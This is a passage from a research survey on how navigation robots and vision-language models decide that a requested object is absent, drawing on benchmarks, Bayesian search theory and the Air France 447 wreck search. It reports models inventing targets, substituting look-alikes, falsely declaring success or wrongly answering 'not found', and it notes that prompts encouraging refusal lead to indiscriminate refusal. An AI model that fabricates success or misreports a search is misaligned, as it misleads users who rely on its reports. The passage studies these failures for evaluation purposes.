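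After fine-tuning, the same small model did much better, declining 83% of the questions it should have, but it had learned which wordings tend to go with unanswerable questions. It did equally well when Wu, Zhou and colleagues replaced the images with random ones. A version trained without any images reached 86%, as did a simple text classifier. The models also gave the same answer to the same question in different buildings.

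VLN-NF may have a similar weakness. GPT-3.5 wrote the false instructions and people wrote the true ones, so the two may differ in style. Some objects may also appear mostly as missing targets. A policy trained on thousands of these instructions could learn to answer NOT-FOUND from the wording, without looking for the object. Su and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so DUET's 13-point advantage over a coin toss may come partly from the text.

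Unanswerable questions also disrupt the search. Wu, Zhou and colleagues rewrote 184 questions for an exploring agent so that they were unanswerable, but kept the same objects and starting points. The agent reached the relevant place in 61.4% of cases, down from 77.2% with the original questions. Of 100 successful searches, 44 became longer and 40 became shorter. The rewritten questions were of several kinds, so the results do not isolate the effect of a missing object.

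### Searches through a whole building

*Vision to Geometry* (Cai, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test closer to ordinary ObjectNav. The test, SEER-Bench, has 60 scenarios in HM3D buildings. In each one, the agent receives five tasks in a row and can use what it saw during earlier tasks. Two of the five are impossible, for example because the object doesn't exist. In the navigation half of the test, the goal may be an object category, a description or a photograph.

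| System | Tasks completed | Scenarios with all five tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Modular GOAT | 18.0% | 0% |
| SenseAct-NN | 29.3% | 0% |
| GraphEQA | 35.0% | 1.7% |
| PredEQA | 38.3% | 1.7% |
| Explore-Mem | 38.7% | 1.7% |
| 3D-Mem | 52.3% | 5.0% |
| 3DSPMR | 68.0% | 25.0% |

Because 40% of the tasks were impossible, a system that never recognised an impossible task could complete at most 60%. All six existing systems scored below that, which Cai and colleagues attribute partly to the systems' inability to detect impossible tasks explicitly. Only their own system, 3DSPMR, passed 60%, completing 204 of the 300 tasks (68.0%). Only 180 tasks were possible, so it must have handled at least 24 of the 120 impossible ones correctly. Before answering, 3DSPMR checks how much of the relevant rooms it has seen. Without that check, it completed 56.3% of the tasks.

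SEER-Bench's main results do not separate possible from impossible tasks. A system that failed an impossible task may have stopped at the wrong object or wandered until its steps ran out. The benchmark therefore shows that missing objects cause failures, but not how many of those failures were false declarations. All the systems that use a VLM ran on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is much weaker than the best models of 2026.

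### Models from 2026

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested newer models on still images. Their RoboAbstention test set pairs 1,250 photographs from robot datasets with instructions that a robot should not carry out. One instruction for each photograph names an object that isn't in it, such as a rubber duck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the missing objects while describing the scene, and a program inserted their names into fixed sentence patterns. The table shows how often each model declined to act.

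| Model | Declined when the object was missing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% |

Newer models did not do better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, declined requests for missing objects most often, while GPT-5.4 went ahead with nine out of ten. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for controlling robots, declined fewer than a third of them. More reasoning made the results worse, with GPT-5.4 Mini declining 12.7% of these requests without reasoning and 4.6% at its highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model devise a workaround.

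These figures overstate the problem for a searching agent. The standard prompt told the model to respond as a robot attempting the task and did not mention that it could decline. Planning to look for an object that isn't in view is often sensible, but a model that said it would scan the desk and pick up the note after finding it was counted as having acted. GPT-5.4 Mini sorted GPT-5.4's failures across all eight kinds of faulty instruction and classed 287 as plans to search, 430 as inventing a target, and 90 as choosing a look-alike, such as a toy apple in place of a real one. The last two groups are the closest equivalents of a false declaration, but Yeke and colleagues do not report how many failures in either involved missing objects.

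Across all kinds of faulty instruction, telling the models that they could decline, and giving them examples, raised the rate at which they declined from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. But RoboAbstention contains no instructions that a robot should carry out, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The drop in precision on AbstainEQA suggests that some of this improvement is indiscriminate refusal.

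Like the planning tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, RoboAbstention involves no movement, so it cannot test whether a model would search properly before deciding that an object is missing. The fourteen models that Zhou and colleagues ran on ObjectNav did move through buildings, but the benchmark was supposed to guarantee that their targets were present. No published test appears to have sent models of that generation to look for something that isn't there. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since Su and colleagues spent about $215 to run MapGPT on all 1,436 instructions and $180 to run Gemini 2.0 Flash.

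## How an agent can conclude that the target is absent

An agent can tell that a building has a bed from one clear view of it, but no single view is enough to conclude that there isn't one, because the bed may be in a room the agent hasn't entered or behind the door of the room it is in. A "not found" answer is therefore based on everything the agent has seen, and its reliability depends on how much of the building the agent searched and how often it recognises the target when the target is in view.

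Suppose a building has ten rooms and a 50% chance of containing one bed, which is equally likely to be in any room. The agent's detector reports a bed in 90% of rooms that have one and 1% of rooms that don't. If it reports a bed in the first room, the chance that the building has one rises from 50% to 91%. If it reports no bed there, the chance falls only to 48%. It drops to 9% only after the detector reports no bed in the other nine rooms too.

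### The chance that the target is still there

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 searches for a bed, each in a building with a 90% chance of containing one. In each search, it sees 80% of the area and recognises 90% of the beds there. Of the 900 buildings with a bed, 720 have it in the area the agent sees, and the agent recognises it in 648. It misses the bed in the other 252 because it overlooks it or never reaches it. The agent also finds nothing in the 100 buildings without a bed, so 352 searches find no bed. In 252 of those searches, or 72%, the building does contain one.

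In general, let π be the chance that the target is present before the search, C the coverage (the share of the area that the agent has seen) and d the detection rate (the chance that the agent recognises the target if it is in that area). The agent finds an existing target with probability Cd and misses it with probability 1 − Cd. If the target doesn't exist, the search is always empty. By Bayes' rule,

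$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-Cd)}{\pi\,(1-Cd) + 1 - \pi}$$

| Chance before the search (π) | Coverage (C) | Detection rate (d) | Chance after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 22% |
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The prior π matters as much as the search. An agent that was 90% sure there was a bed and has looked everywhere once should still think there is about a 50% chance that it missed one. The last row describes an agent that takes the instruction as proof that the target is present, as the standard benchmarks encourage, so no amount of searching can change its estimate.

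This reasoning is much older than ObjectNav. Search theory began in the US Navy during the Second World War, when analysts looked for efficient ways to detect hostile submarines (*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, 2026). Koopman's *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956) developed methods for calculating the probability of detecting a target under given conditions. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a simplified account of his work for rescue planners, the chance that a search succeeds is the chance that the object is in the area searched multiplied by the chance of detecting it if it is there. This is Cd in the formula above.

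The rescue planners' arithmetic leaves out a division that a robot needs when it has to say whether the target exists. In one of the U.S. Coast Guard's examples, an area has a 60% chance of containing the object, and an unsuccessful search that would have detected it three times out of four lowers this to 15%. The 40% assigned to places nobody has searched stays the same, so the updated chance that the object is in the searched area is 15/(15 + 40), or 27%. Planners who only want to know where to look next can skip the division because it doesn't change the ranking of the areas.

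This calculation treats absence as one more possible location, which no search can reach. *Sequential Search and Detection* (Pollock, 1964), a report for the Office of Naval Research, divides the search area into numbered cells and reserves cell 0 for "nowhere in the field". Each time the searcher looks and finds nothing, probability shifts from the examined cells to all the others, including cell 0.

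### Which parts count as searched

The formula assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, which is rarely true of beds. An agent that has seen 80% of a home but none of its bedrooms may have covered only 20% of the places where a bed is likely to be. With π = 0.9 and d = 0.9, the chance of a bed is then still 88%. If the agent has seen every bedroom and little else, it may have covered 95% of the likely places in 40% of the floor area, which lowers the chance to 57%. C should therefore be the probability that the target, if present, is in the part of the home the agent has searched. The share of floor area seen is only a rough estimate of this.

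*SEEK* (2024) describes an inspection robot that keeps such a probability for each room and updates it as it searches. In one run, the only coffee mug was in a storeroom for protective equipment. The robot first searched the rooms where mugs are common, then less likely ones, and found the mug after 25 planning steps. The probabilities usually save time, but when the mug was in a room to which the robot had given a probability below 0.5, the robot did worse on SPL than a simple sweep of all the rooms.

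Whether the agent has seen a place is also a matter of degree, because a glimpse of a table from the doorway may show only a third of its surface. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search*, built a robot memory called ECROM that takes this into account. It divides tables, shelves and other raised surfaces into patches half a metre square and records what share of each patch returned a depth reading. After a failed look, it multiplies the weight of a patch by

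$$1 - p_{\text{det}}\,c$$

where c is the share of the patch in view and p_det is the chance of detecting and confirming a visible target. A patch in full view loses most of its weight, one half in view loses about half as much, and one out of view loses none.

The memory also uses c to interpret what the robot saw on earlier trips through the home. When Wang, Xue and colleagues made it treat every surface as fully inspected on every trip, success in 150 simulated searches fell from 58.7% to 52.0%, a difference of ten searches that could be due to chance. The effect on the memory's estimates was clearer. For each object, they added up the estimated chances of finding it near each patch, which should have totaled 4.76. The total was 5.10 for the full system and 2.32 for the altered version, so counting partly seen surfaces as fully inspected made the memory far too likely to treat objects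 as absent.

ECROM still can't conclude that an object is absent from the home. It ranks surfaces by their relative weight, so an empty look at one surface raises the others in the ranking but doesn't count as evidence that the object is absent. In 22 of the 150 searches the object wasn't in the home, and all 22 count as failures. Adding a "nowhere" entry that no look can reduce would turn the update into the formula above.

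### When the same object is missed every time

The detection rate d has to match the target, detector and viewing conditions of the search. Liu and colleagues measured goal recall on single images at 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.9% for their trained model. If those rates also held for a whole search, an empty search with full coverage and π = 0.9 would still leave a 27% chance that the target is present with Astra, and 67% with the trained model. An agent usually sees an object in several images, so its detection rate for a whole search should be higher, but only if it doesn't miss the object for the same reason in every image.

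The U.S. Coast Guard combines two searches of the same area by multiplying their chances of failure. If the searches have detection rates of 60% and 70%, the chance that both miss the object is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Multiplying is valid only if the two failures are independent. A detector that doesn't recognise a low platform with a mattress as a bed will probably miss it again on a second pass. So will a detector prompted with the wrong words, such as SAM 3 when it is given "see-through object" as the prompt for glass.

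The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how badly a shared cause of failure can mislead a search. Two ships listened for 31 days for the locator beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2019) describe how they later estimated how strongly this silence indicated that the wreck was elsewhere. They capped the sensors' detection rate at 90% within range of the ships' tracks, since estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. Allowing for beacons destroyed in the crash lowered the rate to 77%. The wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. A recovered beacon gave no signal even with a fully charged battery, so the true detection rate was probably zero, however many times the ships passed.

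They handled the failed search for floating debris more cautiously. Aircraft had found nothing for almost six days, which seemed unlikely if the search had worked as planned, so the analysts assumed a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. A robot can make the same allowance. If w is the chance that the detector can't recognise this particular object at all, then the chance of missing it after n complete passes is

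$$w + (1-w)(1-d)^n$$

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a bed is present, and each full pass has a 90% chance of detecting a bed that the detector can recognize (d = 0.9). If the detector can always recognize the bed (w = 0), two passes without a detection reduce the chance that it is present to 8%. If there is a 10% chance that the detector would miss the bed on every pass (w = 0.1), the same two passes leave the chance at 50%, and further passes barely lower it. The agent would learn more from another detector, a different wording of the query or a closer look than from another pass.

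If the chance of completing a search without a false alarm is the same whether or not the target exists, it multiplies both terms in the formula and cancels. False alarms do make empty searches rarer, because they accumulate and many searches end at a confuser. A verifier that removes them also lowers d whenever it rejects a real target. The verifier built by Wu and colleagues dismissed 8.4% of true targets in new HM3D buildings. If a detector proposes 95% of the beds in view and the verifier dismisses 8.4% of those, d is about 87%.

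### How long to keep looking

Whether to keep searching depends not only on the chance that the target remains, but also on how much effort more searching would take and how likely it is to succeed. Pollock modeled a search for a target that is either present or absent. At regular intervals, the searcher declares it present, declares it absent or makes another observation, with separate penalties for each observation and each kind of wrong declaration. His example is a dropped collar button, whose owner can look under the bureau and then under the bed, or give up and take a new one.

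The table is for a home with five equal rooms and a detection rate of 90%. "Next room" is the chance that searching one more room will reveal the bed. After the fifth room, the agent starts again, and its second look at each room is independent of the first.

| Rooms searched, all empty | Bed present (π = 90%) | Next room | Bed present (π = 50%) | Next room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
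| 2 | 85% | 24% | 39% | 11% |
| 4 | 72% | 46% | 22% | 14% |
| 5 | 47% | 9% | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | 8% | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |

When an agent searches for a bed, each room without one raises the chance of finding it in the next new room, because fewer places are left. That chance drops once the agent has seen every room. An agent that gives up after four of five rooms therefore stops when the chance of finding the bed in the next room is highest.

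Suppose a wrong "not found" is as bad as searching 20 more rooms. Another room is then worth searching if the agent has at least a 5% chance of finding the bed there. If the prior probability that the bed is present is π = 0.5, the agent should stop after one full pass without finding it. If π = 0.9, it should make a second pass. In both cases, its "not found" answer has an 8% or 9% chance of being wrong.

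A robot with no rule for concluding that the target is absent can search indefinitely. In *RPT* (2026), the robot succeeded in real searches for a bag and a rubbish bin. But if the detection threshold is too high, the detector may never report the object and the robot "may never terminate".

### ROAM

Su and colleagues built an agent called ROAM for VLN-NF, their dataset of paired true and false instructions. In ROAM, DUET, the trained policy from their comparison, learns only to reach the room that the instruction names. A language model then searches the room by choosing among neighbouring viewpoints. It receives written descriptions of each view and a list of the objects detected. It also receives the distance in each direction to the nearest wall, obstacle or door frame, so that it can favour the larger unexplored parts of the room.

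In Su and colleagues' system, Grounding DINO checks every viewpoint for the target. If its confidence is at least 0.75, the agent answers FOUND. Otherwise the language model continues, and it may answer NOT-FOUND only if it has evidence of an adequate search, has no viewpoints left to visit or has used up its exploration budget. The prompt tells the model to explore all the viewpoints in the room, avoid going in circles and consider whether other objects may be hidden. The system doesn't calculate a probability of absence.

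In the table, all figures are percentages except the last column, which gives the average length of the path inside the room.

| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct answers among those that reached it | Coverage | Path in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 63 | 69.5 | 7.8 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 64 | 82.1 | 9.9 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 66 | 82.8 | 22.0 |

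ROAM gave the right answer in the right room more often than any of the adapted agents, but about three quarters of its lead over DUET came from reaching more rooms. Once inside, it saw 13 percentage points more of the room's objects but was right only one to three points more often, which could be chance. Seeing more objects should make NOT-FOUND more reliable, but it also gives the detector more chances to mistake something for the target, and ROAM answers FOUND after a single detection. Without separate results for true and false instructions, we can't tell how far these effects offset each other.

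When ROAM ran without its trained navigator, the language model reached the room in only 7.8% of episodes. Without the distance readings, coverage fell from 82.1% to 79.2%, but the share of episodes with the right room and answer fell only from 37.6% to 37.2%, about six episodes out of 1,436.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that ROAM is sensitive to the detector's threshold and may do worse in surroundings unlike those the detector was trained on. A low threshold makes ROAM answer FOUND at confusers, while a high one lowers d and makes NOT-FOUND weaker evidence that the target is absent. The invented bed detector from earlier had a hit rate of 95% at a threshold of 0.3 and 60% at 0.7. With π = 0.5, if one complete search found nothing, a bed would still be present in 5% of cases at the lower threshold and 29% at the higher one.

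### False reports of absence

A wrong "not found" may be as bad for the user as a false declaration of success. If the robot leads a user to a sofa instead of a bed, the user will at least see the mistake, but if it wrongly reports that there is no bed, the user may believe it and buy one.

Su and colleagues sorted the episodes in which ROAM, running on GPT-3.5, answered NOT-FOUND although the target was there:

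| Cause | Share of false NOT-FOUND answers |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't reach the room | 55.7% |
| It failed to recognise the object, or was unsure of it | 31.0% |
| It explored the room badly | 13.3% |

These are shares of the errors, and the paper doesn't give the rate at which ROAM made them. The largest group shouldn't contain any NOT-FOUND answers. An agent that never entered the laundry room has zero coverage, so its estimate should be the same as before it set out. ROAM's language model takes over only inside the target room, so these searches presumably ran out of steps on the way and were counted as NOT-FOUND in the audit. ROAM is also designed to return NOT-FOUND when it runs out of budget inside the room. Both cases would be better reported as unfinished searches.

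Inside the room, ROAM made more than twice as many recognition errors as exploration errors, so a better detector would probably prevent more of its false reports of absence than a more thorough route would. DUET saw less of each room and may have the opposite problem, but Su and colleagues audited only ROAM.

Training data can make an agent more likely to give up too early. Half of the instructions in VLN-NF are false, so a policy trained on them learns in effect that π = 0.5. If people misplace objects about once in seven attempts, as in the psychological study that Su and colleagues cite, then π is nearer 0.86 in a real home. After a search with C = 0.8 and d = 0.9, the chance that the target is still there is 22% if π = 0.5 and 63% if π = 0.86. An agent that learned from VLN-NF to give up at this point would be wrong most of the time in such a home. Developers could correct for this by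 training with a realistic share of false instructions or by giving the agent an explicit prior.

### What to report besides "not found"

After an empty search, the agent knows much more than whether it found the target. In the five-room home with π = 0.9, the probabilities after four empty rooms are as follows (rounded):

| Where the bed could be | Before the search | After four empty rooms |
|---|---|---|
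| The room not yet searched | 18% | 51% |
| The four searched rooms together | 72% | 20% |
| Nowhere in the home | 10% | 28% |

Reporting only "not found" would suggest that there is no bed, but a bed behind the one door the agent hasn't opened is much more likely. A useful report would name the rooms the agent searched and the room it couldn't enter. It needn't include probabilities, which users might not trust and which depend on a guessed value of π.

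The agent's report could also include a picture of the closest candidate, such as a daybed in the living room when the building has no bed. The user could then decide whether the daybed will do, which would be better than the agent stopping there and declaring success. ApexNav already stores the information needed for this in its record of "suspected" objects.

An agent can ask the user about things that further searching cannot settle, such as whether "bed" includes a daybed or whether the bed might be in another flat. Asking after every empty room would defeat the purpose of sending a robot, so the best time to ask is when another look is unlikely to help but the target is still likely to exist. This situation arises when the detector always misses the object.

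ROAM does none of this and stops when it answers NOT-FOUND. Su and colleagues leave recovery to future work and suggest rephrasing the instruction, trying other paths or asking for clarification. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) describes an ObjectNav system whose navigation agent tells a supervisor agent when it repeats its path, can't reach a goal or moves for a long time without progress. The supervisor can then change the plan. General-purpose models can report to the user without any special design, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the closing messages after its failed routes.

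Stone and colleagues, the analysts on the Air France search, produced the most complete report of this kind, a map of where the wreck could still be. French investigators published it in January 2011, after two years of failed searches. The map accounted for every earlier search, weighted by how likely each was to have detected the wreck. The analysts doubted that the aircraft's two beacons had survived, so they also drew a second map assuming both had failed. The next search began near the centre of the circle around the aircraft's last known position and found the wreck within a week, in an area where the second map showed a high probability.
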